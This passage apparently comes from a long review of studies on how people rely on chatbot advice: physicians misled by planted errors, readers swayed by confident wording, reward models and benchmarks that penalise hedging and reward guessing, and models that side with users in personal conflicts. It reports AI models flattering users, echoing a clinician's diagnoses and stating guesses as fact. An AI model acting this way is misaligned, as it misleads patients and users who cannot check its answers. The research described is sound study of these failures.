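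Expertise is particularly useful in reading an image, because the evidence is in front of the specialist, who can look at it again. A written case of the kind Qazi and colleagues used requires the physician to weigh many findings, several of which may fit the wrong disease. Seniority may therefore protect physicians less against a chatbot's mistaken argument than it seems to protect radiologists against a false mark on a scan.

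There is even less evidence on training. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and the wrong advice still had a large effect on them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the effect would have been larger without the course. Students in Skitka's flight simulator made about a third fewer commission errors when they had learned about automation bias, and the trial's results are compatible with a similar reduction among the physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later study by the same group as the trial, tests whether prompts at the moment of decision work better.

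### Weighing the errors against the right answers

Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the chatbot's advice for half of one group's cases. This is a sensible way to study the effect of errors, but the results are a poor guide to whether physicians should use a chatbot, because that also depends on how often its advice is right and how much correct advice helps.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same group, measured the benefit of access to GPT-4o. Fifty-eight physicians in Pakistan completed it. On a similar rubric, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, about twice the loss from the planted errors. Even the physicians who received half-wrong advice in the later trial scored far higher than those without GPT-4o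 in the earlier one. This comparison is only suggestive, because the trials involved different people and a different form of help. Still, it suggests the opposite of Teng and colleagues' result, in which reliable help added nothing. This is possibly because the physicians had much more room to improve, since they started from a low score and wrote out their reasoning.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so a physician who always deferred to it would have scored better on average. But LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. According to Qazi, these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed.

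American results were less favourable at first. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that physicians with access to a language model did not perform significantly better than those using conventional resources. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, then tested seventy US clinicians on the same cases with a customised version of GPT-4. It analysed each case independently, compared its conclusions with the clinician's, and criticised both. The researchers reminded the clinicians that the system could make mistakes.

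Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first and saw the analysis afterwards scored 82%, up from 75% for their initial answers. The clinicians faced only the model's own mistakes, not planted errors.

In the group that answered first, gains and losses can be counted case by case. On the final diagnosis and next steps, together worth four points, scores rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13, or roughly eight points gained for each one lost. Some of the gain may come from having a second look, since the baseline was the clinicians' own first answers. Rubric points also don't measure harm, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether such a system is safe would require estimates of how severe the losses are and how likely they are to injure a patient.

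Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. In Everett and colleagues' trial, seeing the AI's advice first led to scores 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The two results are compatible because the model alone scored 87%, well above the unaided clinicians, so deferring to it usually helped. With a worse model, or on cases the model handles badly, deferring would lower the scores.

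Asking the clinician to go first had its own drawback, because the clinician's answer then influenced the model. In a sample of cases where the AI went first, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time, compared with 48% when it had already seen the clinician's answer, despite instructions to disregard it. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. A physician who mistakes such agreement for an independent second opinion will be more confident than the evidence warrants.

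Gains and losses are less lopsided among students. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) studied 185 second-year medical students, who had not yet begun hospital placements. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The weakest students gained the most, which is partly to be expected because they had the most room to improve.

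Students whose accuracy fell and students whose accuracy rose both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. That goes a little beyond the data, since the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped. A student who changed a right answer because of the chatbot would be correct to call it influential. The ratings do show that students noticed the influence and still accepted the bad advice, so making people aware that an AI has swayed them may not be enough to protect them from bad advice.

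The radiography figures give a rough idea of how often an aid must be right to help more than it harms, because they cover both right and wrong feedback. Right feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, so the gains and losses would balance if the aid were right about 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the threshold is about 42%. Most usable products should easily exceed both thresholds. But the averages hide a loss where it may matter most, because students' accuracy on images that did contain disease fell by 3.4 points after the feedback. Missing a disease can do far more harm than raising a false alarm, so a calculation that counts them equally will overstate the aid's benefit.

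Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases and test images, in which nobody's health was at stake. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations. To check whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared the clinical notes of physicians who had its help with those of physicians who didn't. They found no systematic difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans, and consider this compelling evidence that physicians weren't adopting the chatbot's content directly. The finding is reassuring about wholesale copying but much less informative about rare errors, because a handful of wrong diagnoses accepted from a chatbot would barely alter the overall pattern of the notes.

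## Confident wording: how readers respond and what training rewards

The trials with physicians varied whether a chatbot's advice was correct, while other experiments vary how confident the advice sounds. A developer can change a chatbot's tone more easily than its accuracy, and the people whose ratings train the model also respond to tone.

A hedge is wording that signals doubt ("I'm not sure, but maybe it's Nouakchott"). Emphatic wording signals certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott"), and plain wording ("It's Nouakchott") signals neither.

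### How well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

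The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which users normally don't see. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers used the probability of the letter the model chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

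When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence in the answers matched the models' accuracy less closely than the models' internal confidence did. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the average gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy was about 29 percentage points, mostly because people overestimated the accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

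The study's design partly explains this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who knew how accurate a chatbot is on easier questions would have overestimated its accuracy on these.

The findings on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, are harder to explain that way. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% for GPT-4o. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So most of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt did not reach readers.

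In a further experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in either a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement of about nine words. Readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty for all three models.

Long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than bare statements did. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they seem to have taken length itself as a sign of quality. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, which the researchers treat as moderate evidence of no effect. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the model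 was confident.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They used their existing ratings, keeping only the cases in which the two happened to match, such as a "not sure" explanation with low internal confidence or a "sure" one with high confidence. In these cases, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers.

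But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could learn from a well-placed hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they had no better answer and no way to look one up.

### The game with Marvin

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants played a trivia game with an imaginary AI assistant called Marvin. On each turn they saw a question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. The researchers chose capitals few people know, so that players would have to judge mainly by Marvin's wording.

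In one version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's". They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and about as often when it was plain, with no wording about certainty. After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

The other versions lasted 50 rounds, with full answers and feedback after each decision. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Each version had 25 new participants.

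| Marvin's wording | Good decisions in the early rounds | Good decisions in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated throughout | 97% over the whole game | 97% over the whole game |
| Emphatic about five wrong answers early on, then calibrated | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged on five right answers early on, then calibrated | 66% | 98% |

When the wording was calibrated, Marvin was emphatic about right answers and hedged on wrong ones. Players started well, and after about 20 rounds they relied on 99% of emphatic answers and about 1% of hedged ones. People can clearly use hedges when the hedges match the accuracy of the answers.

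In rounds where Marvin was emphatic about some wrong answers, players relied on 73% of those wrong answers, only slightly less than the 81% for emphatic answers overall. This overreliance was not careless, because about 66% of the emphatic answers in those rounds were right. Accepting one therefore earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, compared with zero for looking it up. A player who could not tell which emphatic answers were wrong would have scored best by accepting them all. The wording was at fault because it gave players no way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

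Players who had seen five emphatically worded wrong answers still made only 86% good decisions in the later rounds, even though the wording was reliable again. They also began to rely on hedged answers slightly more than people in the first version did (9% compared with 3%), though every hedged answer in their game was wrong. Players who had seen five needlessly hedged answers recovered completely. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can correct their picture of an underconfident assistant but struggle to do so with an overconfident one.

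That conclusion rests on small groups. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out inattentive people, which probably makes the players look more capable than they were. The game also told people after every round whether they had decided well, which a chatbot's users may never learn.

In the second half of 2023, Zhou and colleagues also put exam questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families to test how they used such wording. The models rarely commented on their certainty unless the prompt encouraged it. When it did, 20% of answers were emphatic and 14% hedged. Only 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

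### The same wording in other languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to include a statement of certainty in their answers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong 15% of the time on average, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The average was 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one.

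These error rates partly reflect each model's overall accuracy in each language. GPT-4o was wrong on about 19% of all English questions, so its emphatic answers were more reliable than its answers overall. The smaller Llama model was wrong on 77% of the German questions and on 77% of its emphatic German answers, so its emphatic answers were no more reliable than the rest.

To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who played a game like Marvin's in English and in their other language. Participants relied on emphatic answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the nearly 90% that Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies used different phrases and different kinds of participants, and both differences evidently affect the rate.

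Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, and GPT-4o did the same when it answered in Japanese. Hedges made up 59% of its markers of certainty in Japanese, whereas nearly all its English answers expressed moderate or strong certainty. The same bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. People take hedges less seriously as warnings where hedging is a normal part of polite speech.

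Rathi and colleagues multiply the share of emphatic answers that are wrong by the rate at which people rely on emphatic answers. The product for GPT-4o is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people accept wrong emphatic answers as readily as right ones, and it combines error rates on exam questions with reliance rates on geography trivia. It is a rough index of risk and would not predict how often people are misled in practice.

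### Hedges in preference data and reward models

If readers act on confident answers and hesitate over hedged ones, the ratings used to train chatbots may also favor confidence. Zhou and colleagues looked for this preference at several points in the training process, beginning with the models. Early GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 base models, which had not been trained on human feedback, hedged more often than they were emphatic. Versions trained with RLHF did the opposite.

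They then tested an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, paired with replies containing only an opening phrase. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 5.89-point lead implies that the plain reply would be preferred to the hedged one more than 99% of the time.

The human choices used to train that reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Raters penalised hedges but did not favour emphatic wording. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

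If that 9% means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, the formula gives plain text a lead of only 0.18 points, far below 5.89. The reward model may have amplified a weak preference, or it may have scored the isolated phrases oddly because it was trained on complete answers. The data also cannot show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Writers and models tend to hedge when they know less, so some of the hedged texts may have lost because they were worse.

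Reward models favor answers with high stated confidence, even when the answer itself is the same. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a standard set of comparisons and attached a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each. Reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when the attached confidence was high (7 to 10) than when it was low (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer in a pair had a high confidence score and the better one a low score, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

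This fits with Zhou and colleagues' finding that emphatic wording scored below plain wording, because Leng and colleagues compared high stated confidence only with low stated confidence, not with no stated confidence. In both studies, wording that admitted doubt scored lower.

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. When asked to rate their confidence on common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a wide spread of scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores. The earlier versions had already been trained on example answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of preference training. Zhou and colleagues' LLaMA-2 comparison could not isolate that effect, because it compared base models with versions that had gone through both kinds of training. Preference training may still not fully explain the models' confidence. Steyvers and colleagues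 suggest that a model that has already given an answer will tend to continue with text that supports it, whatever the raters preferred.

### Attempts to correct the reward

One of two remedies Leng and colleagues tried was to retrain the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low confidence attached. The aim was for high confidence to raise the score of an answer that raters chose and lower the score of one they rejected. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model trained this way had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than with standard training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

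The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

$$\text{adjusted score} = r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r* is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 with a stated confidence of 90% gains 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 points, but would lose 0.8 if the stated confidence were 10%. An answer that scores 0 loses 0.8 points at 90% confidence and gains 0.8 at 10%.

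Both remedies reduced calibration error on the two model families tested and kept accuracy about the same or improved it. Neither uses new information about which answers are true, which makes them easier to apply but also limits them. They treat an answer that raters chose, or that the reward model scored above average, as deserving confidence. If a persuasive wrong answer earns a high score, the adjustment trains the model to be more confident in it.

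Newer reward models still penalize hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had examined and one that led a public ranking. It compared direct answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

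Fein and colleagues' correction works inside the reward model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. The researchers averaged these lists over many hedged answers and over the same answers stated directly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *p*, that roughly represents hedging. For any new answer with the list *h*, they subtract the part that lies along that direction:

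$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α set to 1, this removes the whole component, and the model computes its score from what remains. The correction reduced the penalty in all five reward models. Afterwards, the models tended to score the direct version higher on questions they could answer correctly and the hedged version higher on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

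The method was less reliable when the answers carried labels of low, medium or high confidence. Full correction raised the link between the favoured label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, whose use of the labels had already been informative. Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected scores for hedging, so it is unknown whether users would see better-placed hedges.

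Their results on length show how a correction can go too far. The older OpenAssistant model favoured long answers, as did the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Developers of newer reward models curated their training data to prevent this, and several of those models err in the opposite direction. When the researchers padded a right answer to a mathematics problem from about 170 words to 480, these models more often gave a higher score to a shorter wrong answer. A developer who added points for every hedge could expect a similar overcorrection.

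### Why tests reward guessing

Like ratings, the tests that developers use to compare their models discourage admitting doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mainly from OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these tests reward a model for bluffing. The paper is about hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements.

Some of a language model's mistakes begin in its initial training on large amounts of text. Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so if the text does not contain enough information to tell them apart, a model that fits the text well will produce some invalid statements. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

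Later training could teach a model to avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but this would lower its score on most tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its grading instructions than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

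If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. With a 30% chance, guessing earns an average of 0.3 points. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than abstaining.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs a point. The guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better. In general, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. For a model with probability *p* of being right, the average score for answering is

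$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 90% means 9 points. At the 75% threshold, the 30% guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points.

A hypothetical example shows the effect on a ranking. On a 100-question test, two models can each answer 60 questions correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40. The model that always guesses gets 12 more right, for a total of 72, while the model that abstains on all 40 scores 60.

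| Scoring rule | Model that guesses (72 right, 28 wrong) | Model that abstains (60 right, 40 unanswered) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72 | 60 |
| 1 point off per error | 44 | 60 |
| 3 points off per error | −12 | 60 |

The two models have the same knowledge, but the one that states guesses as fact scores 12 points higher on a leaderboard that counts right answers. A developer who chooses between versions by that score will choose that model.

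Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the well-known benchmarks still reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question. Without a stated threshold, it is unclear whether a model should give its best guess or answer only when sure. Stated thresholds would also let researchers check whether a model answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

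The arithmetic is correct, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the problem it explains. They report no experiment in which new scoring rules led a developer to build a model that bluffs less. The right penalty also varies with the harm a wrong answer does. One of the ten benchmarks, SWE-bench, checks whether a model's repair to a program passes automatic tests. A programmer who runs such tests loses little from a failed repair and might prefer an attempt with a 30% chance of success to no attempt, but a patient asking about a drug dose would not want an answer that unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect real harm but call this impractical, so they settle for somewhat arbitrary thresholds that are openly stated.

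### Abstention in later models

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 are long out of date, and their error rates do not describe current models. Some later models decline to answer much more often. The findings about readers depend less on which models were tested.

The change has been uneven. SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions, counts right answers, wrong answers and questions not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, models designed to spend longer reasoning, declined questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model recognise when it doesn't know. Yet a later reasoning model, o4-mini, hardly ever declined. OpenAI's article about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last three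 rows below are derived from OpenAI's figures.

| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, 1 point off per error | −4 | −51 |

By accuracy, the usual measure, o4-mini is slightly better. For every 100 questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Anyone who would have believed those wrong answers is much better off with the newer model. The newer model also shows that a developer can choose to accept a slightly lower accuracy score, so the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe puts pressure on developers but can be resisted.

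Even so, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong more often than right when it answered. With a penalty of one point per error, it would have scored higher by declining every question. These results come from one test of two small models, reported by the company that made them. OpenAI also says GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but still does so. It adds that some models get close to 100% on simple tests like this one, so the problem increasingly concerns harder questions, including ones that nobody can answer from the information available.

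The count of unanswered questions doesn't measure how confidently a model words its answers, which also matters to readers. A model can decline more often and still state its remaining answers in the same flat, confident tone, and Marvin's players treated a plain statement almost exactly like an emphatic one. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that the reward models of 2026 would still push models toward that tone.

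### When a hedge helps the reader

Admittedly, a chatbot that hedged everything would be no use to anyone. Kalai and colleagues note the extreme case, in which a model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error.

Hedges are more useful when a chatbot leaves them off most of its correct answers. Suppose it gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. If it hedges all of them, the hedges don't help the reader tell which are wrong. She can look up all 100, which defeats the purpose of asking, or ignore the hedges and accept 20 errors. If it instead hedges 25 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, she can look up those 25 and accept the other 75, of which 70, or 93%, are right.

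If a chatbot hedged everything, people would probably also start to discount its hedges. The Japanese results suggest this, since people there discounted hedges in a language where hedging is common, though they learned to do so from a lifetime of Japanese conversation rather than from a cautious chatbot. Needless hedges also worsen decisions immediately. Marvin's players made good decisions only 66% of the time while Marvin was hedging on some right answers, compared with 76% while Marvin was emphatic about some wrong ones. After 20 rounds the game returned to good calibration and the players recovered, but a chatbot that hedges by habit would stay poorly calibrated.

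When both answers are right, raters have good reason to prefer a direct answer to a hedged one. In Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking, direct right answers come first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers. But a rater who can't check the facts will also prefer a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, even though the hedged one is better.

The models Steyvers and colleagues tested had internal confidence good enough to guide such hedges, at least on questions with short answers. It is less clear whether this holds for a page of advice, where only some sentences may deserve doubt. Numerical confidence is precise but soon becomes absurd in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of being 1/365 certain of a birthday. A well-placed hedge also helps only readers who can act on it. Marvin's players could look up the capital, but participants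 in the study by Steyvers and colleagues still got the questions wrong after learning which answers to doubt.

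## Chatbots that take the user's side in personal conflicts

Readers could look up the answers to the exam and trivia questions in the experiments on wording, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a partner can rarely check its answer that way, and the chatbot hears only one side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for serious conversations, and nearly half of single adults under 30 had used it for relationship advice.

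Earlier research mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with factual claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng and colleagues study "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with what the user said. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the answer contradicts the user's statement but affirms their actions.

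### How often the models sided with the user

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen on three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer by a newspaper columnist or a forum user.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers took only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
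- 6,560 single sentences describing acts that could harm the writer or somebody else, such as lying about having sent documents.

For the first and third collections, GPT-4o labelled each answer as endorsing the user's action, rejecting it, or doing neither explicitly. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among the answers that took an explicit stance.

The paper's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. Human advisers endorsed the user 39% of the time on the advice requests, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at 58%. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list rates for each model that range from 77% to 94% and average 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. On the Reddit posts, the models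 sided with the poster 51% of the time, compared with 0% for the forum. The 49% is probably the average of these two gaps, 48 and 51 points, which comes to about 49.5.

The endorsement rate leaves out most answers, because most took no explicit stance. The preprint's counts give the shares of all answers to the advice requests:

| Stance on the user's action | Human advisers | Average of the 11 models |
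|---|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 12% | 25% |
| Rejected it | 19% | 3% |
| Took no explicit stance | 68% | 72% |

(The human figures add up to 99% because of rounding.) The models approved about twice as often as people and objected about a sixth as often. They differed from human advisers more in how rarely they objected than in how often they approved. By this count, two small models, Mistral-7B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, approved no more often than the human advisers.

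The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks. The forum had judged every poster in the collection to be in the wrong, so a model answering at random would also have sided with the poster half the time. Some individual answers do look like flattery. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The top comment said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable.

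The average endorsement rate for the harmful acts was 47%, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. No human answers exist for comparison. The sentences vary widely in seriousness. One writer considers forging a supervisor's signature, while another decides to do nothing because he doesn't have to do anything. GPT-5's rate of 57% covers only the 8% of its answers that took an explicit stance, so it openly approved of only about 4% of the sentences. Some of its other answers may have helped the user carry out the act without comment, but the researchers could not count these because the people who checked the labels did not reliably agree on which answers were neutral and which approved implicitly.

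Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, using a version of GPT-4o from before the April 2025 update that made it notorious for flattery. The exact rates do not apply to the many newer models released since.

### What agreement did to people

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans compared an agreeable adviser with a critical one. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data.) The first two used four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, although his brother's wife miscarried three weeks earlier. Forum users had judged the poster wrong, but GPT-4o's reply supported the poster. Participants imagined being the poster and read either that reply or a critical one that followed the forum's reasoning.

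In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. In a typical case, the participant had upset a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, or as the opposite. Both versions had to stay polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an apology unless the user asked about one.

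| Agreeable minus critical, in points | First scenario experiment | Second scenario experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
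| Intention to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave most of these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, and the trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 7. Willingness to repair combines three statements: that the person should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

The effects on people's judgment were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people had already formed a view of their own quarrels. The reported percentages imply that willingness to repair averaged roughly 4.4 after the agreeable chatbot and 4.9 after the critical one. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so the agreeable chatbot weakened people's inclination to make amends but generally did not remove it.

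The letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute were consistent with the ratings. After critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after agreeable advice. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason is that the agreeable chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical one.

### A neutral tone and an AI label

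In the first scenario experiment, half the participants read a reply in a neutral, machine-like tone, and the other half read one in a close friend's tone ("Hey there"). The tone did not significantly affect how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A less friendly chatbot could therefore distort people's judgment just as much.

Tone did affect trust in the adviser's integrity. With neutral wording, trust was 0.61 points higher for the agreeable reply than for the critical one. With warm wording, the difference disappeared, mostly because people trusted criticism more when it was worded warmly. This hints that a chatbot could criticise people without losing their trust by being warm. But both chatbots in the live experiment had instructions to be empathic, and people still trusted the agreeable one more.

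The second scenario experiment tested whether it mattered who participants thought had written the reply. All replies were worded neutrally, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had written them and others that a person had. Participants rated replies labelled as human higher on quality and trust, by as much as 1.09 points for integrity. Yet the label made no significant difference to how much a reply that agreed with them changed their view of the conflict. Gaube and colleagues similarly found that the label affected radiologists' ratings of advice but not their reliance on it.

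People who saw their adviser as more objective also responded more strongly to agreement. Participants rarely seemed to notice that the agreeable chatbot was biased. In written comments on the live chat, 7% described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical chatbot. These figures include only people who raised the point unprompted, so the true shares may be higher.

### A critical chatbot as the comparison

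All of these differences are between a chatbot that always approves and one that always disapproves. The one-point gap in feeling right could come from approval making people feel more justified, disapproval making them feel less justified, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral condition because people often took neutral answers as implicit approval.

A University of Michigan experiment helps separate the two effects because it measured people's confidence before and after the advice. Atakan Atamer and colleagues gave 482 US adults one of three dilemmas with no objectively right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, according to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* Participants made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it, then received an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning.

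Users became more confident when the AI agreed with them. Disagreement did not significantly lower their confidence, but it made them more likely to see the AI as machine-like and poor at understanding emotions, and less interested in using AI for similar conversations. These results suggest that most of the difference in confidence between users of an agreeable adviser and users of a critical one comes from the effect of approval, while criticism mainly makes users less willing to use the AI.

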